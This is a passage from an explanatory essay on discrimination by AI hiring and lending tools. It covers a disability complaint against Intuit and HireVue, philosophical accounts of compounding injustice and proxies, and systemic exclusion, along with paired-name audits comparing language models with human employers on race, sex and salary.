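If Friedman is right, the allegation about faulty AI scoring fails. The complaint offers only indirect evidence that AI scored this interview. D.K. infers from the return address and generic wording that the feedback was automated. Her allegation about the captions would survive, because it doesn't depend on whether AI assessed her answers. D.K.'s supervisors had praised her communication, so if software marked her down for it, she suffered a disadvantage that she had not suffered under them. If a person watched the recording and reached the same verdict, she suffered a kind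 of disadvantage that existed long before AI scoring.

The complaint has no publicly known outcome. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a page by some of D.K.'s lawyers, does not report one. Bussing, in *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?*, predicts a settlement but notes that outsiders can see little of an administrative agency's process.

A federal policy change adds to the uncertainty. In September 2025 the EEOC planned to close nearly all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a worker who sued the agency after it dismissed her charge under the policy. The law firm Benesch notes that charges alleging both intentional and unintentional discrimination may continue. D.K.'s lawyers appear to allege both,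 so the federal part of her case may have survived. The policy is an instruction to EEOC staff and does not cover Colorado's agency.

The ACLU (2026) filed a similar complaint in California in October 2026 against the vendor Criteria. One of Criteria's tests asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism and may screen out autistic people who could do the job.

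### Why copying can also be wrong

Compared with the people it replaced, software that copies their decisions creates no new disadvantage. This is a poor defence when those people were prejudiced, because the employer was never entitled to act on their prejudice. It is harder to say what is wrong when the software relies on accurate records. For example, Black Americans have less wealth on average than white Americans, partly because of past discrimination, so an accurate lending model is likely to give them lower scores on average, even without data on race.

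The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that a lender who acts on such scores may be "compounding injustice". *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) explains that, in her view, decision-makers compound an injustice when they add to the harm it did to someone and take the injustice or its effects as a reason for doing so.

One of Hellman's examples is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. Past abuse may predict a shorter life, but the insurer makes the victim pay for what somebody else did to her. By contrast, suppose an entrepreneur opens a shop near a competitor who is struggling after a robbery. The new shop makes the effects of the robbery worse, but the entrepreneur does not compound the injustice unless the robbery was a reason for opening there. An employer can compound an injustice by rejecting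 an applicant for a low test score caused by unjustly poor schooling, because the rejection makes the effects of that schooling worse and is based on one of them.

Hellman regards this as a reason against a decision, but one that stronger reasons can outweigh. She doesn't think the problem is unique to AI. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, she argues that data-driven decisions may compound more injustice than before because organisations may use more data for more types of decision.

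Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a distinct wrong. He thinks much of the appeal of Hellman's examples comes from a more general concern for people who are badly off through no fault of their own. Charging people more because they were born with a weak heart would also seem harsh, though nobody wronged them. He also imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has suffered little racial injustice. An employer rejects her because of a generalisation about Black candidates that is true only because of injustice to others. Her rejection seems wrong in much the same way, though it doesn't add to any earlier injustice against her. Eidelson suggests that such decisions remain troubling because they convey that the decision-maker is comfortable with the injustice.

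Eidelson's own explanation concerns future effects. He argues that an inequality is more harmful when it is "patterned", meaning that it follows a socially important trait such as race or sex, than an equally large inequality without a pattern. If employers expect less of a group, its members have less reason to invest in skills, which then confirms the expectation. Where people live and socialise mostly within their own group, one person's failure to find work also reduces the contacts and opportunities of others. Stigma makes the rest of society less willing to help. Accurate selection contributes to this process by giving further opportunities to people who have already had more of them.

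On this view, there would be a problem even if an employer could predict perfectly who would do the job best. Real predictions make the problem worse, because disadvantaged people who would excel tend to have less in common with people who succeeded in the past, so a cautious model misses them more often. Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* similarly argues that racial inequality in risk assessment comes from prediction itself, not from a particular algorithm.

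Eidelson's explanation also has drawbacks. Under it, the rejected applicant has no complaint of her own, because she matters as someone whose success would improve the pattern. It includes no reason to help equally disadvantaged people outside any socially important group. It also depends on consequences, as Eidelson acknowledges. If a bank relaxed its criteria and many of its new Black borrowers defaulted and lost their homes, the pattern might get worse, which would be a reason to keep the original criteria.

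The two theories disagree most clearly in two kinds of case. Survivors of domestic abuse come from every social group, so raising their premiums might add little to any pattern of disadvantage between groups, but Hellman can still explain why it seems wrong. A minimum height for prison guards excludes more women than men. Eidelson can object that the rule keeps women out of jobs, whereas Hellman accepts that no earlier injustice made women shorter. Both have probably identified a real reason against copying old disadvantages. Neither reason amounts to a ban, but an employer that reproduces a disadvantage needs a better justification than the fact that it already existed.

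### Rejection by everyone at once

One employer has little influence on a society-wide pattern, but a product that thousands of employers use may have a lot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Creel and Hellman argue that such scale can make even an arbitrary rejection a moral problem.

The argument begins with the claim that arbitrariness alone wrongs nobody. Suppose a bank's data happen to include several people called Jamila who defaulted, so its software learns to reject applicants with that name. Suppose also that the name has no connection with race or any other protected trait. The policy is arbitrary because it loses the bank good customers. But the bank does not owe it to applicants to pursue its own profits efficiently, and Jamila can try another bank. If the bank had promised to use different criteria, she might have a complaint, but it would be about the broken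 promise.

If every bank uses the same software, however, Jamila can't borrow at all. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion from so much of an important area of life needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule provides none. An accurate rule serves the lenders' interests, but that may not justify a severe exclusion. The severity depends on how many opportunities the person loses and how much they matter. Competition between vendors may not solve the problem, because different products trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

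Systemic exclusion means that every decision-maker rejects the same person because all use the same or similar systems. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is about 0.1%. If all ten use one screener, the chance is 50%. In both cases the average applicant passes five screenings and each employer rejects half of its applicants, so no employer would see anything unusual in its own figures.

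The 0.1% figure is too low for human recruiters because their decisions are not independent either. They look for similar qualifications and may share prejudices. Suppose half of the applicants have an 80% chance of passing each screening and the other half have a 20% chance. Each employer still rejects half of its applicants, but about 5% of people now fail everywhere. This is a fairer baseline for judging a shared screener, and the shared screener's 50% rate is still far higher.

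A shared screener might also be more accurate than independent recruiters. If it wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants and each recruiter wrongly rejects 30%, the average qualified applicant does better with the software. But the software shuts that 5% out everywhere, whereas almost no qualified applicant would be rejected by every recruiter. The software is therefore preferable if the duty concerns aggregate outcomes, and the recruiters are preferable if it gives absolute priority to the worst-off.

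*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how often commercial AI systems fail on the same cases, using eleven datasets of text, images and speech. Some people received a wrong result from every available system, and improvements to individual systems rarely helped them. In skin diagnosis, these shared failures showed racial disparities that did not appear among human experts, which made them a new disadvantage relative to human judgment.

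Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Errors were also correlated in a résumé-screening task. Neither study followed real applicants from employer to employer, so the share of jobseekers whom similar software shuts out everywhere is unknown. But the results suggest that switching vendors would offer limited protection, and Creel and Hellman instead propose adding some randomness to decisions.

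### Groups that the law does not name

The people a shared system excludes may have nothing in common except a feature that lowers their scores. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter discusses groups that algorithms create. Some are familiar, such as dog owners or video gamers, while others have no everyday name, such as people with similar web traffic or clicking behaviour. None of these groups is legally protected, so discrimination law offers them little help unless they overlap with one that is.

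Wachter limits her claim to groupings that work in practice like traits people cannot change. People who don't know that their clicking behaviour counts against them, or what it supposedly reveals, can do nothing about it. The claim does not cover an applicant who is rejected for lacking a driving licence, because she knows she needs to get one. This limit is Wachter's answer to the objection that all selection creates a group of losers, and that an employer could not choose anyone if the law protected them all.

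People who write their own résumés may face a new disadvantage when AI systems screen applicants. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) found that language models tended to choose résumés they had generated over human-written versions, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. For example, if 20 of every 100 applicants with human-written résumés were shortlisted, about 25 to 32 of every 100 who used the employer's model would be.

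Recruiters have always had their own tastes in writing, but they could not favour a particular model's prose before such models existed. The disadvantage also affects some people who do use AI, because the models tended to favour résumés they had written over those written by other models. Applicants can adapt their writing, but they would have to guess which model each employer uses.

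## How AI judges compare with human judges

An employer that compares its software with the recruiters it replaced needs to know how each treats different groups. Pass rates alone cannot show this. If recruiters interview 30% of male applicants and 25% of female ones, the recruiters may be prejudiced, or the men may have been better qualified. Researchers separate these explanations with a paired test, in which they submit two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name.

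A single pair of applications proves little. If Emily gets an interview and Lakisha does not, the recruiter may have filled the last slot in between. Over thousands of pairs, such chance events should favour each group about equally, so any remaining gap comes from the names. The method can only test for groups that an application can signal, and it usually ends with the employer's first reply. A name may also suggest something besides race, such as social class.

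### The human baseline

Much of the recent research on AI takes its human baseline from *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters. They sent more than 83,000 invented applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US firms. Most jobs received eight applications in four pairs, each with one distinctively white name and one distinctively Black name. Two identical résumés would have looked suspicious to a recruiter, so the researchers assigned schools, previous jobs and other details at random. These differences average out over so many applications.

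Within 30 days, the firms contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. An applicant with a Black name therefore had to send about 109 applications to get as many replies as one with a white name got from 100.

The gap to compare with an AI system's average gap is 2.1 points, the average over all the applications in the original study. Some later work quotes 1.6 points instead. Kline and colleagues report 1.6 as the gap facing one baseline type of applicant, a man under 40 whose résumé lists no associate degree, clubs or pronouns. They also give 1.6 as one estimate of how much the gap varies between firms.

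Employers varied widely around this average. The fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. The estimated gap was 4 points among car dealers and related businesses, but about 1 point among banks. Firms with more centralised hiring had smaller gaps, perhaps because staff followed rules instead of using their own discretion. The average gap between men and women was almost zero, but some firms favoured men and others women. Clothing retailers, for example, favoured female names by about 6 points.

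Whether software creates a new disadvantage therefore depends on who adopts it. A system with a one-point gap against Black applicants would be an improvement at a typical car dealer but would create a new disadvantage at a firm that had treated both groups equally.

This baseline is not purely human, because 83 of the 108 firms used outside platforms to run their application sites, and these platforms often advertise automated screening. But the race gap varied little between platforms, so screening software probably does not explain why some firms discriminated more than others.

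### Language models and interview decisions

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a similar test of fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers created four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one candidate at a time, and had it answer yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

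The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. These pairs add equally to both groups' totals, so the gap depends only on the other 1,396, called discordant pairs. In 953 of them the model accepted only the candidate with the white name, and in 443 it accepted only the candidate with the Black name. White names therefore received 510 more acceptances out of 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points.

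Chance is very unlikely to produce such a lopsided split. If race made no difference, about 698 of the 1,396 discordant pairs would go each way. The researchers used McNemar's test, which measures how far the split departs from an even one. The test takes the difference between the two counts, subtracts 1 as a correction, squares the result and divides by the number of discordant pairs. Here that is 509² ÷ 1,396, or about 186, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the usual 5% level. The four pairs for each advertisement are not independent, but the result held when the researchers allowed for this.

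Employers' gap in contact rates between applicants with white and Black names averages 2.1 percentage points, almost the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's gap in acceptance rates. Gao and colleagues write that the model's gap is larger, but they use an incorrect figure of 1.6 points for employers. The similarity can mislead, because the employers contacted only 24% of applicants, whereas the model accepted 91%. The model rejected roughly 8% of candidates with white names and 10% of those with Black names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter. Among the employers, who rejected most applicants anyway, it raised that risk by about 3%.

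Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models that completed this test favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points.

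The table shows seven of the models. A positive gap favours white or male names, and "n.s." marks a gap that is not statistically significant. The last column shows the share of discordant race pairs.

| Model | Released | Accepted | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) | Discordant race pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
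| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) | 7.4% |

Names can influence decisions even when the gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini accepted only the white-named candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 904, which nearly cancel out. Some of these differences may be noise, since a model can answer the same question differently even on settings meant to prevent this. But a model might also favour white names for some jobs and Black names for others, much as the employers differed over men and women.

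Gao and colleagues suspect that the reversal comes from post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from a mass of text. On this account, GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a bias in its training text, developers then overcorrected, and later refinements brought OpenAI's models close to neutral. The study did not test this explanation. Only one of its models dates from before 2024, so the evidence for a change between generations is weaker than the number of pairs suggests. The newest model, GLM-5.1, still favoured Black names by 1.60 points. Size may matter too, since the small Llama model in the table had the largest race gap, while a much larger Llama released four months later had almost none.

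A preference for Black names does not make up for other employers' preference for white ones. A white applicant who misses an interview because of his name has suffered direct discrimination, just as a Black applicant would have. His disadvantage is also new if the previous recruiters ignored names.

### Language models and salaries

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found that AI models estimated higher salaries for men. They took 2,484 public résumés without names and made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. Five models read every version in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior HR expert trained in fairness. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82% of the female average. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715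 a year.

However, the male and female versions differed in more than name. One candidate appears both as Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her), an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and as Mr. Ryan Allen (he/him), a "technical" professional and "technical lead". The researchers chose this wording because people often describe women and men this way. But an employer might pay a technical lead more than a people manager whatever their sex, so the main study cannot show how much of the gap is a response to sex itself.

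To separate the effects of the candidate's identity and the wording, Keita and colleagues tested four of the models on 300 of the résumés, also pairing male names, titles and pronouns with the feminine descriptions, and female ones with the masculine descriptions. With the description held constant, a male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate in three models, by 1.2% to 1.5%, but raised the estimate in the senior role in only one, by 2.0%. Masculine descriptions raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.9%. Both identity and wording therefore contributed to the original gap.

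The models also suggested jobs and wrote short recommendations. The first job they suggested was managerial slightly more often for male versions, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points, though the masculine descriptions could explain this. The recommendations used more words about warmth for female versions and more about assertiveness for male ones. Much of that difference came from the models repeating words the researchers had put into the résumés, but a recruiter who reads only the recommendation would still see it.

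### Why the two studies can both be right

Differences in the questions asked, the signals of sex used and most of the models tested could explain why these studies seem to disagree about whether language models favour men or women. GPT-4o-mini helps to separate these explanations because both studies tested it. It accepted women for interview more often than men, by 1.85 points, yet in the ordinary recruiter's role it estimated $899 more for the male versions of the résumés. When Keita and colleagues held the descriptions constant, a male name, title and pronouns no longer brought any detectable advantage. For this model, much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from the wording of the résumés.

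Wording does not fully explain the different results. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points, while the DeepSeek model in the salary study, possibly a different version, gave salaries about 1.5% higher when the name, title and pronouns were male. The type of question may also have mattered, because asking whether someone should get an interview calls for a decision, while asking for a salary can amount to asking what such a person usually earns. Women still earn less than comparable men, so a model could predict higher pay for men without favouring them as candidates. An employer that used this estimate to set its offer would copy the existing pay gap. Keita and colleagues did not test why the results differ, so this explanation is only one possibility.

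One system could shortlist a woman because of her sex, and another could suggest a lower salary for her for the same reason. An employer that tested only the shortlisting system would conclude that its software favoured women.

Keita and colleagues published their study in November 2026, but several of the models they tested were old by then. OpenAI had already retired GPT-3.5, and GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024. The study is good evidence that a model's bias can depend on what it is asked to produce, but weaker evidence about the systems that employers now buy.

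Other research supports the reversal for interview decisions. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to the instructions produced biases of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. A 12-point bias is several times larger than most of the gaps in the table. Gao and colleagues gave the models only the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement, so their results may understate the bias that would occur with a full job description.

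### People and models on the same task

Studies that test only AI models need a human baseline from elsewhere, but Lerman and Dover gave the same tasks to models and people. They ran 43,200 simulations with five models from OpenAI and Google and recruited 1,000 human participants. The scenarios included lending money and hiring a babysitter, and the descriptions of the person being judged varied in competence, benevolence, integrity, age, sex and religion.

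People and models both placed more trust in those who seemed competent, kind and honest, but the models responded more strongly and consistently. For example, when employees in the scenario rated a senior manager, signs of high competence raised the models' ratings of competence by 3.58 points on average and people's by 1.57. In the donation scenario, the three traits explained less than 1% of the variation in how much people gave. The models also kept the three traits more separate, while people tended to form one overall impression, so that someone who seemed competent seemed kinder and more honest too. Psychologists call this a halo effect.

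The models showed stronger demographic effects than people did, mostly in the two scenarios that involved giving or lending money. Most models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. Being Jewish added between about $2,000 and $14,000 to the loan, depending on the model, and being 60 instead of 20 raised a donation by as much as $1,700. Demographic bias was small in the babysitter and travel scenarios. When judging a manager, people showed some demographic bias, while most models showed little.

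The study probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. Each scenario had an average of 200 of the 1,000 participants, each with their own standards, whereas the researchers ran each model many times. A bias of the same size is therefore much harder to detect in the human answers, so not finding one is weak evidence that people were unbiased. The participants were also not professional lenders, and none stood to lose money on a bad loan.

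In both this study and the salary study, men tended to do better when a model had to choose an amount of money. One reason may be that an amount can reveal a small preference that a yes or no would hide. Two studies are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to test amounts separately from decisions. A model's consistency protects applicants from a loan officer's bad mood, but it also means that any preference for men affects every woman the model judges.

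### Experiments with real applicants

Two field experiments used real applicants, but they automated different parts of the process. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. The applicants were seeking entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). A review of the field, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), reports that the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. The main comparison covers 53,660 of these, and the other applicants could choose their interviewer.

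The AI only asked the questions. Human recruiters assessed every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human (for example, 112 in every 1,000 rather than 100). An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), reports that job starts rose by 18% and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%, so new staff seem to have been about equally likely to stay whoever had interviewed them. The researchers found that the AI's interviews were more structured and consistent, which was associated with recruiters getting more useful information.

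These results show that a system can change who gets a job without scoring anyone. Because people did the judging, the results cannot show that AI judges more accurately or more fairly. The experiment also provides little evidence on fairness. In an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Jabarian says that applicants interviewed by AI reported half as much gender discrimination as those interviewed by a person. That figure comes from a participant survey, and people cannot always tell whether an interviewer or a recruiter has discriminated against them.

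*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compares a commercial AI tool with professional recruiters as judges of job applicants. More than 3,000 people applied for real jobs in the United States as programmers, web designers and content creators. The tool and the recruiters independently scored the same 1,019 interviews, so differences between their scores cannot be due to differences between applicants.

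Compared with the recruiters, the tool gave higher scores to women and underrepresented racial minorities (mainly African American and Hispanic applicants) and lower scores to men, white applicants and Asian applicants. Shortlists based on its scores included over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority applicants than shortlists based on the recruiters' scores.

These differences alone do not show who was right, because the tool might have avoided the recruiters' prejudices or introduced a bias of its own. To find out, Avery and colleagues looked at the applicants' careers a year later, including whether they had a job and how senior it was. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting success as the recruiters' scores. The recruiters scored differently depending on the time of day, relied too much on the answer to the first question and gave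 candidates similar scores.

This is some of the best evidence that an AI system can judge people better than recruiters do, but the tool's scores may have affected the outcomes they predicted. Most Fortune 100 companies use the tool, so some of the applicants' later employers may have relied on it when deciding whom to hire. Those employers may also have been prejudiced, so getting a job is an imperfect measure of ability.

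The interview format worked against women even though the scoring did not. The researchers asked most applicants to record their answers without an interviewer. This reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points compared with having no interview, whereas a live online interview reduced it by 17. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. In a separate experiment, the researchers traced the reluctance to a belief that recorded interviews are less fair and attract more competition. An employer that switched to recorded interviews and AI scoring at the same time might shortlist a larger share of the women who finished but lose others who never started. It could avoid this by using the tool to score live interviews.

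### Groups and settings that remain untested

The experiments show that an employer can replace recruiters with software without carrying over the usual penalty for Black names, and that at least one commercial tool rates women and some minorities more highly than recruiters do. They do not show that AI judges are generally fairer or less fair than human judges. The findings may not hold for other groups, or for the same groups when the software has a different task.

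Evidence about AI judges is thinnest for some of the groups that face the most human discrimination. Keita and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly all paired tests and similar experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found discrimination against disabled, older and less attractive candidates at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. Yet the large test of fourteen models covered only race and sex. Keita and colleagues also cite a smaller study in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when it mentioned disability-related awards. The disadvantage that D.K. alleged against Intuit and HireVue concerns how software handles speech, so changing the name on a written application cannot test for it.

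Even studies of race cover few groups. Most compare Black and white candidates, and few include Arab applicants. Keita and colleagues included Arab and Native American versions, but in their check, models recognised the intended group in only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the white ones. This makes the differences between groups hard to interpret, and those differences also varied from model to model. The study used only male and female pronouns, so its results don't cover non-binary candidates.

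Separate averages for race and sex can also hide bias against people of a particular race and sex. Among the large US employers, the penalty for a Black name was 1.4 points greater for women than for men. The pattern may differ with a language model. Keita and colleagues cite another study, covering about 361,000 résumés, in which a GPT model favoured women but marked down Black men. A test that reported only an average for each sex would show that men did worse, but not that race mattered too.

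Most of the evidence comes from hiring for junior posts, and the results may not carry over to other settings. For example, Gao and colleagues cite lending research in which machine learning made predictions more accurate but widened racial disparities, because some groups gained more from the extra accuracy than others. The loans in Lerman and Dover's study were hypothetical. None of these experiments compares AI with caseworkers who decide on benefits, landlords who choose tenants or managers who assess their own staff.

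Most of the experiments also tested a general model with a short instruction rather than a finished product. A vendor may use a different model, write longer instructions or combine several scores, and any of these could change the size or direction of a bias. An employer therefore cannot predict how a screening product will treat its applicants just by knowing which model it uses.

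## Discrimination when the group is never named

Software can be unfair even if it is never given names, race or sex. An employer might assume otherwise from the experiments described so far, many of which changed only the name on an application. The bank in the mortgage case made the same assumption, which computer scientists call fairness through unawareness. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains why this approach often fails.

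### How software reconstructs the group

Most data about people contain many features that differ slightly between groups. When the chapter was written, for example, visitors to Pinterest in the United States were slightly more likely to be female. One such feature reveals little about a person's group, but a browsing history contains hundreds of them, which together can reveal it.

Features that each reveal little about a person's group can together identify it much more accurately. Suppose two groups are equally large, and the average of some feature differs between them by a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Someone who guesses a person's group from that feature alone will be right 54% of the time. With 25 such features, all independent, the best guess is right 69% of the time. This rises to 84% with 100 features and about 98% with 400. Real features overlap,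 so accuracy rises more slowly in practice.

An algorithm can learn to discriminate against a group without being told to look for it. During training, it adjusts the weight it gives each feature until its predictions fit past outcomes. If women received lower ratings in the records, any combination of features that picks out women will improve the fit, so the algorithm gives that combination weight. If the builders delete the column for sex and retrain the algorithm, the weight moves to the remaining features, and the new rule may be essentially the same as the old one. The chapter imagines a start-up that predicts people's incomes from their DNA. Its predictions would be better than guesses because DNA reveals ancestry, which is correlated with income in some countries. Deleting a few genetic markers would not stop the predictions from relying on ancestry.

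A language model reads a CV as text, so there is no separate column for sex that could be deleted. The applicant's sex may be evident from a mention of a netball team, a career break or the way she describes her work. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites earlier research in which numerical representations of people's professional biographies contained information about their sex.

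Their own experiment, however, shows that removing a label can help. They asked six small language models how strongly to recommend jobs to candidates whose profiles stated a sex or a race, and found that this explicit label was the main cause of the bias. But the profiles were otherwise identical, so nothing else could reveal the group once the label was gone, which is rarely true of real CVs.

### Postcode and loan repayment

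Suppose 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people in a segregated city apply to a bank for loans. Each lives in one of two postcodes, North or South. The bank's software has each applicant's postcode but not their race. It estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from past borrowers in the same postcode, and approves anyone whose chance is at least 85%.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 800 | 200 |
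| Black applicants | 200 | 800 |
| Share who repay, in both groups | 90% | 80% |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

The bank approves 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants. Yet their repayment rates are much closer, at 88% and 82%. The threshold turns a gap of six percentage points in repayment into a gap of 60 in approval. Of the 800 refused applicants who would have repaid, 640 are Black.

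Most lenders know more than a postcode, and better information would let them tell reliable applicants in South from the others. But a reliable person in a poor area may have little evidence that she is an exception. The philosopher David Gray Grant calls this problem "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### When a feature is a proxy

The encyclopedia sets out four accounts of what it means to use postcode as a proxy for race, and they differ on whether the bank did so. They also differ on a case, loosely based on a real one, in which software marks down applicants for engineering jobs if they graduated from certain women's colleges.

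On the simplest account, a feature is a proxy for a group if it matches the group closely enough. Postcode easily qualifies in the invented city, where 80% of people in South are Black and 80% of Black applicants live in South, but it might not in a less segregated city. Having attended one of the women's colleges matches in only one direction, because nearly all their graduates are women but most women studied elsewhere. The US Supreme Court considered a similar mismatch in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a case about a state that preferred veterans for civil service jobs. Almost all veterans were men, but the court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because many non-veterans were also men. Anyone who uses this account has to decide how close the match must be, and in which direction.

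Prince and Schwarcz instead call a feature a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the group. Attendance at the colleges is a proxy if the software marks their graduates down merely because women did worse in the employer's records, but not if the colleges really taught less engineering. This account is appealing because a ban on using sex would achieve little if employers could use a feature that is useful only because it reveals sex.

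Postcode is not a proxy on this account, because it also reflects wealth and income. In the table, Black and white neighbours repay equally often, so knowing an applicant's race would not improve the prediction. Suppose instead that white applicants repay 90% of the time and Black applicants 80%, wherever they live, perhaps because employers lay off Black workers first. The repayment rate is then 88% in North and 82% in South, so the bank makes the same decisions as before. Postcode now predicts repayment only by revealing race, which makes it a proxy. A bank without data on race cannot tell these two situations apart.

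On a third account, a feature is a proxy if past injustice against a group explains why the feature picks out the people it does. Postcode qualifies, since housing discrimination helped to create segregated neighbourhoods. Women's colleges are harder to classify. Many of them opened because established colleges refused women, but their recent students chose them over mixed ones. The drawback of this account is its breadth. Past injustice also helps to explain who has savings or a degree, so many ordinary lending criteria could count as proxies for race.

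Finally, some people hold that a trait is a proxy only if someone uses it with the intention of picking out a group. On this view, a bank that avoids a district in order to avoid its Black residents uses postcode as a proxy, but a bank whose software found the pattern unaided does not. The Supreme Court also relied on intention in *Feeney*, where it found no evidence that Massachusetts had adopted its hiring preference for veterans in order to exclude women. This account fits machine learning badly, because an algorithm can find substitutes for sex without anyone intending it. It also raises the question of whether a trait used with good intentions is a proxy. Some legal scholars, including Hellman, think a university may favour applicants from poor districts in order to admit more Black students, and others disagree.

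None of the four clearly makes both practices wrong in every version of the two cases. Whether a bank may use postcode therefore depends on what makes discrimination wrong, not just on whether postcode is a proxy.

### Whether such features are part of race or sex

All four accounts assume that race or sex is separate from its proxy. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) rejects that assumption. Researchers often draw causal diagrams in which sex is one point, with arrows leading from it to features such as a person's degree subject. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that these diagrams misrepresent sex, because sex as a social category is made up of social relations and meanings.

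Hiring software might learn that mathematics graduates make good programmers. Families and schools steer boys towards mathematics and girls away from it. If being likely to study mathematics is part of what it means socially to be male, software that rewards a mathematics degree is already taking sex into account. One could similarly argue that living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what it is to be Black in America. A bank that judged people by neighbourhood would then be judging them by race, even if it had deleted race from its data.

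This view also raises a problem for comparisons of "otherwise identical" people. If lower income is part of what it is to be Black in an unequal society, then comparing Black and white applicants with the same income leaves out some of what the comparison is meant to measure. Weinberger replies that researchers can keep the causal approach if they study the signals of race or sex. This suits paired tests well, because a researcher who changes the name on a CV only has to observe how a recruiter or a model responds, without imagining the same person with a different race. But the test then measures only the response to that signal, and a model that ignores names may still respond to other signals.

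Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view has its own problem. If nearly everything that differs between men and women is part of sex, almost every hiring criterion acts on sex, but an employer still needs to know which criteria are wrong. According to the summary in *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), they answer that a diagram of what makes up a category would give people the information they need to debate that question, though it would not settle it.

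### Dialect

The clearest evidence that language models respond to unnamed groups concerns dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the matched guise, a linguistics method in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. Language models were given short texts in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and in standard American English. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart began "I am so happy". The models then made predictions about the writer of each text without being told the writer's race.

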